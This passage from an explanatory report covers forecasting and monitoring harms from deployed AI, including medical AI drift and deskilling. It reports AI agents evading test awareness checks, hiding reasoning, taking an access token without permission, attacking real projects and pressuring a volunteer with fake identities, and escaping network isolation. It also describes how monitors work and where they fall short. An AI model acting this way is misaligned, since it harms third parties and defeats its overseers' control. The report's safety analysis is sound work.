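| 100,000 | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

A developer that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 such queries would almost always see nothing wrong. It could still predict from the trend that among 100,000 queries, one would probably succeed about a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a test of 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query in 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86 percent of cases. That is much less precise than a factor of 1.5, but the forecast covered a hundred times as many queries as the test. Across all their forecasts of the riskiest query, they underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries rather than focusing on the riskiest,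 underestimated it 72 percent of the time.

Most of these tests measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, because collecting thousands of answers to every query would have taken too much computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) count harmful answers of any wording. They alter a copy of the model so that it often gives harmful answers, then weight each harmful answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the copy. If half of the copy's answers are harmful and each is 5,000 times less likely in the original, the original's rate of harmful answers is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling.

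Checking a single answer to each request can also miss most of the requests that lead to harmful answers. When the researchers took only the most probable answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests produced a harmful answer. When they took 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 percent produced at least one. One harmless-looking rewording raised another model's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent.

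Angell and colleagues then used 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. This supports the general approach, but the test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves. The group used to check the predictions was only a little more than twice as large as the group used to make them. The researchers also divided the reworded requests at random, so most of the original requests had versions in both groups.

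Neither method finds new kinds of harm, because someone must first specify the behaviour. Both also assume that test queries resemble real ones, but attackers can change their wording as soon as they learn what works.

### Whether models notice the test

Evaluation awareness could undermine any forecast, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of findings by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, reports that such awareness rose from 1–2 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent in experimental models. When researchers removed the awareness, covert harmful behaviour increased. OpenAI has also written that awareness has already affected alignment test results.

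Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting, up from 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 percent. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

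Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises, and it sometimes attacked software projects outside its assignment. Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced its actions. The test overstates the danger of a model that attacks only targets it correctly recognises as fake, but a model that mistakes real targets for fake ones could do serious damage.

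Replaying ordinary chats removes most of the clues that a model is being tested, because the messages come from real users. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether each transcript came from a test. It classified as tests 5.4 percent of real conversations, 5.1 percent of replayed ones and at least 98.9 percent of those from standard evaluations, many of which had obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Reasoning about graders or oversight, which researchers call metagaming, appeared in 0.12 percent of real conversations and 0.076 percent of replayed ones. It appeared in 76 percent of conversations from tests designed to tempt models into reward hacking.

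### Replaying an agent's work

An agent is harder to replay than a chat. It may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and the files and websites it used have often changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses.

To make them realistic, this second model can consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and some read-only network services. Williams and colleagues showed a judge pairs of real and simulated runs from OpenAI employees' programming work. When the second model had none of these aids, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. When it had all of them, the judge did so 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

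Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' Codex tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged run, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications and took a secret access token from a running service to read Slack messages without asking permission.

This replay was less convincing than the chats had been. Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of the tasks and Sol in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original work. The judge picked Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6 percent of the time. OpenAI considers this second measure more informative because several different models had produced the original work. Both measures suggest that the replay still contained some clues that it was simulated.

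Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol on tasks where neither model mentioned being tested, so awareness of being tested is less likely to explain the whole improvement. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than earlier models to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. If Astra doesn't mention a test, that is weaker evidence that it didn't notice one than it would be for an earlier model.

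### Users who have not changed yet

Replay replaces one reply in an old conversation and then stops, so it cannot show how the user would have responded. If a new model is warmer than the old one, a lonely user may return the next day and confide more, but the old conversations don't record that. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments that simulated several turns, but they were counting faults in replies, not effects on people. A replay of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o might have revealed the extra flattery, but it could not have shown how months of it would affect someone.

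Replay forecasts call for caution even when they cover only single replies. The forecast for emotional reliance was a slight fall with GPT-5.4, but the real rate rose about two and a half times. Differences between the replay and the live product may explain much of this error, so it does not prove that users had changed.

In this study, relying on older conversations made the forecasts only moderately less accurate. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the live product, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Using the most recent conversations might reduce that error further, because rates often varied more from week to week under one model than they changed between releases. Edits to the system prompt may account for some of that weekly variation.

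But the GPT-5 models followed one another in the same app and did much the same work. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about models that can suddenly do new things. When OpenAI introduced dots, it had no earlier conversations to replay in which an always-running agent texted its owner unprompted.

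## Years of observation in medicine

A developer can check a forecast about single replies within weeks, but it rarely learns what happened to the people who read them. Hospitals record what happens to their patients, and outside researchers have used those records for years to check AI systems already in use. They have sometimes found that a system performed much worse than its developer had reported.

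### A sepsis warning that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes. Epic had developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

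Researchers usually summarise the accuracy of such a model with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18 percent of all hospitalisations. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of hospitalisations, so only about one in eight hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis.

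Epic had not miscalculated, but one of the Michigan researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that it had identified sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could score well on some patients without adding new information.

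*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital therefore could not rely on Epic's figures, or on those of a hospital with different patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* reports that several of Epic's other prediction tools, including one for readmissions and one for missed appointments, also had lower and more variable accuracy in outside studies than in Epic's own.

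### A better version, and what its score leaves out

Epic released a revised model in November 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own records, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that had switched to the new version. The old version kept calculating scores in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The table gives the range across the four systems, with each version set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

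| Measure | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The revised model was better at every site. This time Epic's own figures, an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, were close to what outsiders measured. But the cutoff score needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's cutoff could miss many patients or send its nurses far too many alerts.

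The results also leave out some of the sickest patients. The model is unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, and the researchers followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. This exclusion removed 30.1 percent of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model detects 60 percent of the rest, it detects about 42 percent of all cases, though doctors may notice patients who arrive that ill without software.

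A model's measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers score it by patient or by prediction. Suppose a patient's score peaks on Monday and sepsis begins on Friday. Monday's alarm counts as a success if researchers judge the model by each patient's highest score, but as a false alarm if they judge every score by what happens in the next few hours. In one evaluation of the revised model, the AUC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each alert followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

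Hospitals also have to adopt an improved version to benefit from it. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study. The 2026 study did not measure the revised model's effect on deaths, so it is not evidence that the model saves lives.

### When the hospital changes around the model

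A model that passes a local test can still get worse as the hospital's routines change. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a sepsis model that has learned to treat a doctor's order for a lactate test as a sign of danger. If the hospital starts ordering the test for many more patients, the order becomes a much weaker sign of danger, although neither the model nor the disease has changed.

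The measured effect of drift depends on the metric. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model that was trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 to predict which ones the hospital would admit, then run on patients from the next six years. Its AUC improved slightly, from 0.860 to 0.875, but its average daily error in the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022.

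Both results can be true because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Suppose 150 people arrive each day and the model's estimate for each is 5 percentage points too low. The ranking is unaffected, but the hospital will be short by seven or eight beds. Some of the increase may not be drift, since the 0.04 figure comes from the model's training data, on which models usually perform best.

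Retraining helped, but retraining every three months did not improve the ranking over retraining every six months (average AUC 0.892 versus 0.893). A hospital that retrains its model also has to ask whether the old version has affected the new data.

### How a successful warning spoils its own data

Suppose that 30 percent of patients with a certain pattern of symptoms deteriorate without treatment. A model learns this and alerts the staff, whose treatment prevents two thirds of the cases. The records now show that only 10 percent of such patients deteriorate. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, and the model raises alerts only for risks above 20 percent, the new version will not alert staff to these patients.

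| Version | Risk learned from earlier records | Alert? | Patients who then deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | Yes | 10% |
| Second | 10% | No | 30% |
| Third | 30% | Yes | 10% |

This is an example of performative prediction, in which a model changes the outcomes it predicts. Real hospitals would usually mix old and new records and see a less regular pattern, but the second version can still underestimate the risk to the patients the first one helped.

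In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), Vaid and colleagues simulated the problem with data from about 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. After one retraining on records that its own alerts had influenced, a model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity, meaning its ability to avoid flagging patients who are not in danger. One model can also distort the data used to build another. When they built the death model after a model for kidney injury was already in use, the death model lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity. These losses depend on how often staff follow the alerts and how well the treatment works, which hospitals rarely know in advance.

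Scotland's health service has faced this problem. It gives family doctors a score for each patient's risk of an emergency admission, and the doctors may act on it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission in Scotland* describes how their actions could distort the data for the next version. The developers' solution was to show doctors the higher of the old and new scores. This makes some patients look riskier than they are, but it keeps patients from losing their doctor's attention because earlier care worked.

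A model can also make its own predictions come true. If doctors withhold a demanding treatment from patients whom a model expects to die soon, more of those patients may die soon, and the model will look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows when this happens and finds that a drop in a model's measured accuracy can be a sign that the model is helping patients. A monitoring team that rolls back every model whose accuracy drops might therefore remove useful models and keep harmful ones.

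With sepsis, the distortion can go in either direction. Treatment after an alert may prevent the illness, which makes the alert look false. But the usual research definition of sepsis requires a doctor to order antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alert can prompt both orders, which makes it look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this second effect and found no noticeable change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to the revised model. This is only partly reassuring because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the original model. Ideally, both versions would have run silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients.

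### Doctors who found less without the software

Deployed AI can also change the skills of the people who use it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get cancer later. Since late 2021, four Polish centres have had software that marks possible growths on the screen, which was switched on or off depending on the date.

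In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

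No test of the software would have revealed this drop, because it occurred in examinations that did not use the software. A European medical society had warned in 2019 about loss of skill, but the researchers told an interviewer quoted by The Hospitalist that they had expected a small effect at most.

They suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive without it. An earlier experiment offers some support, as doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was helping. But several other things changed at the same time:

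- The later patients were slightly younger, and doctors found adenomas in 14.8 percent of patients under 60 but 35.6 percent of older ones. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower than before. They could not adjust for everything, and the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases.
- Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more people from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and busy doctors may look less carefully.
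- The detection rate fell most at the two centres where it had been highest. A rate that is high partly by luck tends to fall afterwards whatever anyone does, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

The detection rate with the software switched on was also puzzling: 25.3 percent, lower than the doctors had achieved without help a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Different patients or a heavier workload could have lowered detection both with and without the software. Lost skill could also have lowered both rates, because the software can mark only what the doctor points the camera at.

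### Follow-up studies of lost skill

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
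| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more with the software. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, so the trial found no lasting learning or loss. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years and also found no decline in unaided detection. However, doctors may improve over that time for other reasons, which could hide a loss.

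The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish one.

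The Polish researchers, replying to letters about their study, called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials. In a letter published with that reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply be moving their attention to other parts of the job, which becomes dangerous if a hospital does not preserve the skills it needs when the software fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. Hospitals can do both without knowing whether or why skills will decline.

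### What a before-and-after study can establish

A study like the Polish one can show that a rate changed and roughly by how much, and it can draw attention to a harm that nobody was measuring. It cannot by itself identify the cause, because anything else that changed at the same time could also explain the change. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* lists background trends and regression to the mean among the common problems in studies of deployed medical AI.

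Measuring for longer before the change helps show whether the rate was already falling. A comparison group over the same months helps more. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that US veterans' hospitals put colonoscopy software in 42 randomly selected facilities and compared them with 97 others. Detection rose with the software for doctors at every skill level. A national event like the Polish suspension of screening would have affected both groups, so it could not easily have caused the difference. But this study measured the benefit of having the software, and measuring lost skill would require a similar comparison of examinations done without it.

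Randomised trials give stronger evidence about causes, but they often take a year or more. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out that the developer may have replaced the model before the results arrive.

### Approving updates before they exist

Regulators face a related problem when manufacturers retrain medical devices. Requiring permission for each retraining may leave patients using an outdated version while they wait, but if manufacturers can change a device freely, its original approval soon means little.

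The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this through predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. In its application, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what benefits and risks it expects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as each one passes the agreed tests. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

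An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software shows the user how to move an ultrasound probe, so that a nurse without special training can get a usable picture of the heart. The manufacturer could improve the algorithm under its plan.

The authorisation is evidence that reviewers found the planned tests adequate, but not that later updates helped patients. To learn whether they did, researchers would have to follow patients across the updates. An agreed test could also miss a problem. If a plan had required only an AUC of at least 0.86, the hospital admission model would have passed on its average over the whole period, even though its bed estimates got worse. A test on recent records would also inherit any distortion that the previous version had caused. The plans are better suited to foreseeable changes, such as support for a new ultrasound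 probe, than to unforeseen harms.

The UK may adopt something similar. In September 2026 an independent commission set up by the country's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published recommendations after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. It proposes that new AI models start with a limited authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would use the models under close supervision until the models proved safe in practice. Monitoring would continue for as long as a device was in use, and the public could look up reported incidents.

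The commission also wants the MHRA to be able to authorise future changes in advance and fine manufacturers that break the law, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. These were still proposals when MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) announced that a government response would follow. Supervised early use depends less on predicting the harm than a change control plan does, but it needs people to do the supervising. The head of the Health Foundation, which did research for the commission, said the real test would be whether the health service had the staff and systems to monitor AI at the necessary scale.

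### From hospitals to chatbots and agents

The sepsis model predicts one condition, and the hospital later records whether the patient developed it. Chatbots answer questions on any subject, and usually nobody records whether the advice was right, so outsiders cannot calculate an AUC for ChatGPT's advice on divorce or debt, even if they have all the conversations.

Medical software also changes slowly enough to study. More than three years passed between the release of Epic's revised model and the first outside test at several health systems, and the model was still in wide use when the results came out. Chatbots change much faster, so a three-year study of one would describe a product that had been replaced long before the study ended, though its findings about users could still be valuable.

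Outcome feedback could arise in chatbots too. Suppose a chatbot learns to suggest a crisis line when users write in a certain way, and most of them then get help. If the developer later trains a risk detector on what happened to these users, the detector may learn that such messages are harmless. The developer can reduce this danger by recording which users got the suggestion, but would also need to know what happened to them afterwards.

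The medical evidence also gives a reason to test people and software together. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Newer models are more capable, but a model's high score still does not show what its users will do with it.

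The medical findings on loss of skill may apply most directly to other fields, because skill loss depends more on people's habits than on the type of software. A company whose programmers supervise coding agents could have the programmers find bugs without AI help for a few hours each month. It would have to start before introducing the agents to have a baseline.

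## What monitoring after release detects, and how systems are stopped

A hospital eventually finds out which of its patients had sepsis, but the developer of a chatbot or an agent usually has only the conversations, logs of the agent's actions and whatever people choose to report. Developers search this material in several ways, some of which require knowing much more about a harm in advance than others.

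| Method | What it needs beforehand | Can it find a harm nobody listed? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter trained on named harms | A definition and many examples | Only if the new harm resembles a listed one |
| Count with an alarm | Something to count and its usual level | Yes, if the harm changes the count |
| Automatic grouping of conversations | Enough similar conversations | Yes, if the harm is visible in the text |
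| Reports from users and staff | Someone who reads them | Yes, if people notice the harm and connect it with the AI |
| Incident database | Reports or news stories | Yes, but usually after the harm is public |

### Filters and false alarms

To build a filter, a developer defines a harm, such as help with a cyberattack, and collects messages that do and do not fit the definition. The developer uses these messages to train a classifier, a program that scores each new message. If the score is above a threshold, the software blocks the message or sends it for review.

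When a harm is rare, most of the conversations a classifier flags are harmless. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, and the classifier catches 95 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. In a million conversations, it will flag 95 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

Developers therefore often run a check that uses little computing power on everything, and a more intensive one on whatever the first check flags. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a system for models in training and testing. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent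 to the cost of the computing it covers.

A filter can partly recognise a new harm that resembles an old one, as the monitor in the GPT-5.5 system card did. But a filter built to catch requests for weapons is likely to miss excessive praise, which doesn't resemble them. Developers can add a new harm to the filter, as Vassilev recommends for new attacks, but only after someone has found it.

### How long an alarm takes

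Detecting an increase in a rare harm by counting cases takes longer than it might seem. Suppose a developer checks a random 20,000 conversations a day for a harm that normally occurs in 1 in 10,000, so it finds an average of two cases a day. If the rate doubles after an update, the average rises to only four.

The daily count also varies by chance. If the cases are independent, the probability of exactly k cases on a day when the average is λ is

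λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

The daily number of cases follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is two, the chance of seven or more cases in a day is 0.45 percent, so an alarm set at seven goes off falsely about once every 220 days. If the average doubles to four, the chance rises to 11.1 percent, so the developer takes about nine days on average to notice. A lower threshold would detect the doubling sooner but cause more false alarms, and a higher one would do the reverse.

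| Alarm at | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cases a day | 60 days | 5 days |
| 7 cases a day | 220 days | 9 days |
| 8 cases a day | 2.5 years | 20 days |

With the alarm set at seven, the developer still has about a 10 percent chance of having noticed nothing after 20 days. If the public has a billion conversations a week, nine days at the doubled rate would add almost 130,000 harmful conversations.

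Checking more conversations helps a lot. With 100,000 checked a day and an alarm at 20 cases, false alarms occur about every 290 days and the average delay falls to two days. Adding up counts over several days can also shorten the delay.

Scoring errors have the opposite effect. If the classifier also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, the daily average of flagged conversations rises only from 22 to 24 when the real harm doubles. To keep false alarms about as rare as before, the developer has to set the alarm at 36, and the average delay grows to about 76 days. A developer that tracks 100 separate harms, each with a false alarm every 220 days, will also have to investigate a false alarm about every two days.

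Such alarms can miss a gradual increase. A harm that grows by 1 percent a week doubles in about 70 weeks, but it is always only 4 percent more common than it was four weeks earlier. A developer that keeps updating the "usual level" may never notice the increase. It can avoid this by also comparing each month with a fixed earlier month, such as the one before a major release.

These figures apply only if the developer is already counting the harm or something it affects. OpenAI caught the faulty version of o4-mini because it was counting content flags. In early 2025 it was not counting signs of distress, so no threshold could have helped detect them.

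### Grouping conversations without a list of harms

In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that looks for patterns in conversations without a preset list of harms. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and groups the summaries whose numbers are close. The model then names the groups and arranges them under broader headings, and staff look into any group that seems odd. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a clear violation.

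Anthropic later used a related method for agents that operate a computer. A model summarises each session, then summarises many of those summaries together. This can reveal schemes such as click farms, where each click is harmless and the fraud is visible only in the pattern. The automated search that OpenAI's researchers could have used to find calculator hacking before release also works without a complete list, but it looks for misbehaviour in individual replies.

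Grouping conversations can also miss harms. To protect privacy, Clio leaves out groups with too few users. Suppose a developer analyses a million conversations and hides every group smaller than 500. A harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations would appear only 100 times, too few to form a visible group, however serious the harm is. Someone also has to choose what the summaries describe. If they describe only the topic, flattering and honest answers about business plans end up in the same group.

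The text of a conversation also doesn't show what happens afterwards. Rao and colleagues quote Clio's designers, who warn that Clio cannot establish what users intend or directly observe AI's full effects on society. For example, a user who follows bad advice about a loan may never mention the loan again.

### Reports from people

Users and employees describe problems in their own words, so they can report ones that nobody listed in advance. They were the first to notice the goblins, and GPT-4o's rollback followed a weekend of public complaints. But people report only what bothers them, so someone who enjoys being flattered has no reason to complain. Rao and colleagues consulted experts who warned that most users ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer tend to be unhappy.

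Outsiders can learn about harms from incident databases, including those run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These can record a new kind of harm, but each has its own criteria, and the experts said entries depend heavily on news coverage. The databases also cannot show how often a harm occurs, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported. If entries rise from 10 to 20, the harm may have doubled, twice as many people may be using the product, or journalists may have become interested.

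Some harms produce no incident. If the Polish doctors did lose skill, each growth they missed would have looked like an ordinary oversight, and only their detection rate across hundreds of examinations could reveal the change.

### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues collected many such problems in NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026. Their three workshops, in April and May 2025, brought together 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium.

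Participants devoted a larger share of their discussion to human factors, such as whether answers are clear and useful, than the 87 reviewed papers did, while the papers focused more on security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting how people and AI systems influence each other. Participants asked, for example, how to record changes in users' behaviour and how to monitor flattery.

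For harms that are slow or spread across many people, the report describes several gaps:

- Developers lack agreed measures of whether a system is good for people, and often have no baseline from before it arrived.
- Following the same users for a long time takes extra record-keeping, and one participant said that approval for even a low-risk study of people can take months.
- An incident log may miss a harm that is spread over thousands of people and too small to observe in any one of them.
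- The correct answer, which a developer needs in order to score a system's output, often arrives late or never.

Nobody had settled who should do the monitoring. A company that builds a product on someone else's model sees its customers but not how the model was trained, while the model's developer may not know what the product does. Participants pointed out that monitoring costs money and that companies have little incentive to publish what they find.

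The report is a good guide to what practitioners worry about, but it does not measure how often monitoring fails. Its quotations come from notes rather than recordings, and its literature search ended in June 2025, before the two sets of incidents described below.

### How a test in Britain went wrong

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing how well seven models solved hacking exercises on simulated networks. It had given the models internet access to download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models in 10 of the 122 runs acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

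In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of harm, though it said harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided.

The behaviour began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team received an alert about data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes, and within about an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

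The team found the problem because it was already watching for unusual traffic and the agent happened to use Tor. Nobody had written a rule about agents that deceive volunteers, so the discovery could have taken longer if the agent had used an ordinary connection. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. It says such monitoring could have caught the behaviour sooner, and it is now introducing some.

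AISI also acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the exercise appear to have no permitted solution, but the agent sometimes misbehaved even when the instructions were correct.

The 10 runs do not provide a rate for ordinary use, because the public cannot use these models with the same settings. AISI was unsure how far the agent believed it was in a simulation.

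### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had a similar problem earlier that month. During an internal test of hacking ability, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Agents that should have been isolated from each other had also exchanged messages through an internal service for distributing software. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), reports that the service became unstable and stopped on July 4, and that OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals could, in hindsight, have led to a faster response.

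On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. The reasons were the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the highest level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules. During the pause, engineers strengthened the barriers around training and extended monitoring to more of it. Under the new rules, the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity.

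In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a review for the evaluation group METR, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found several new weaknesses in the monitoring as it stood before these changes.

On September 20, an agent practising research on a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The new system's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports.

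OpenAI had relied on a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the training was safe enough. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet and monitoring detected it, but detection did not lead to a prompt stop.

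The company then paused training, evaluation and the use of tools for all its most capable models until October 1. It found the cause, added two independent barriers and decided to restart the affected model's training from the beginning. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company also expects to pause again as new problems appear.

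The August pause evidently did not make the barriers secure, since an agent got through them a month later. The September escape was much less serious and the monitor detected it quickly, which is some evidence that the extra monitoring was worthwhile. Outsiders cannot yet judge the second pause by its results. OpenAI has described what it changed, but a few weeks without a known escape are weak evidence that none will occur.

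### A faster stop and more reviews

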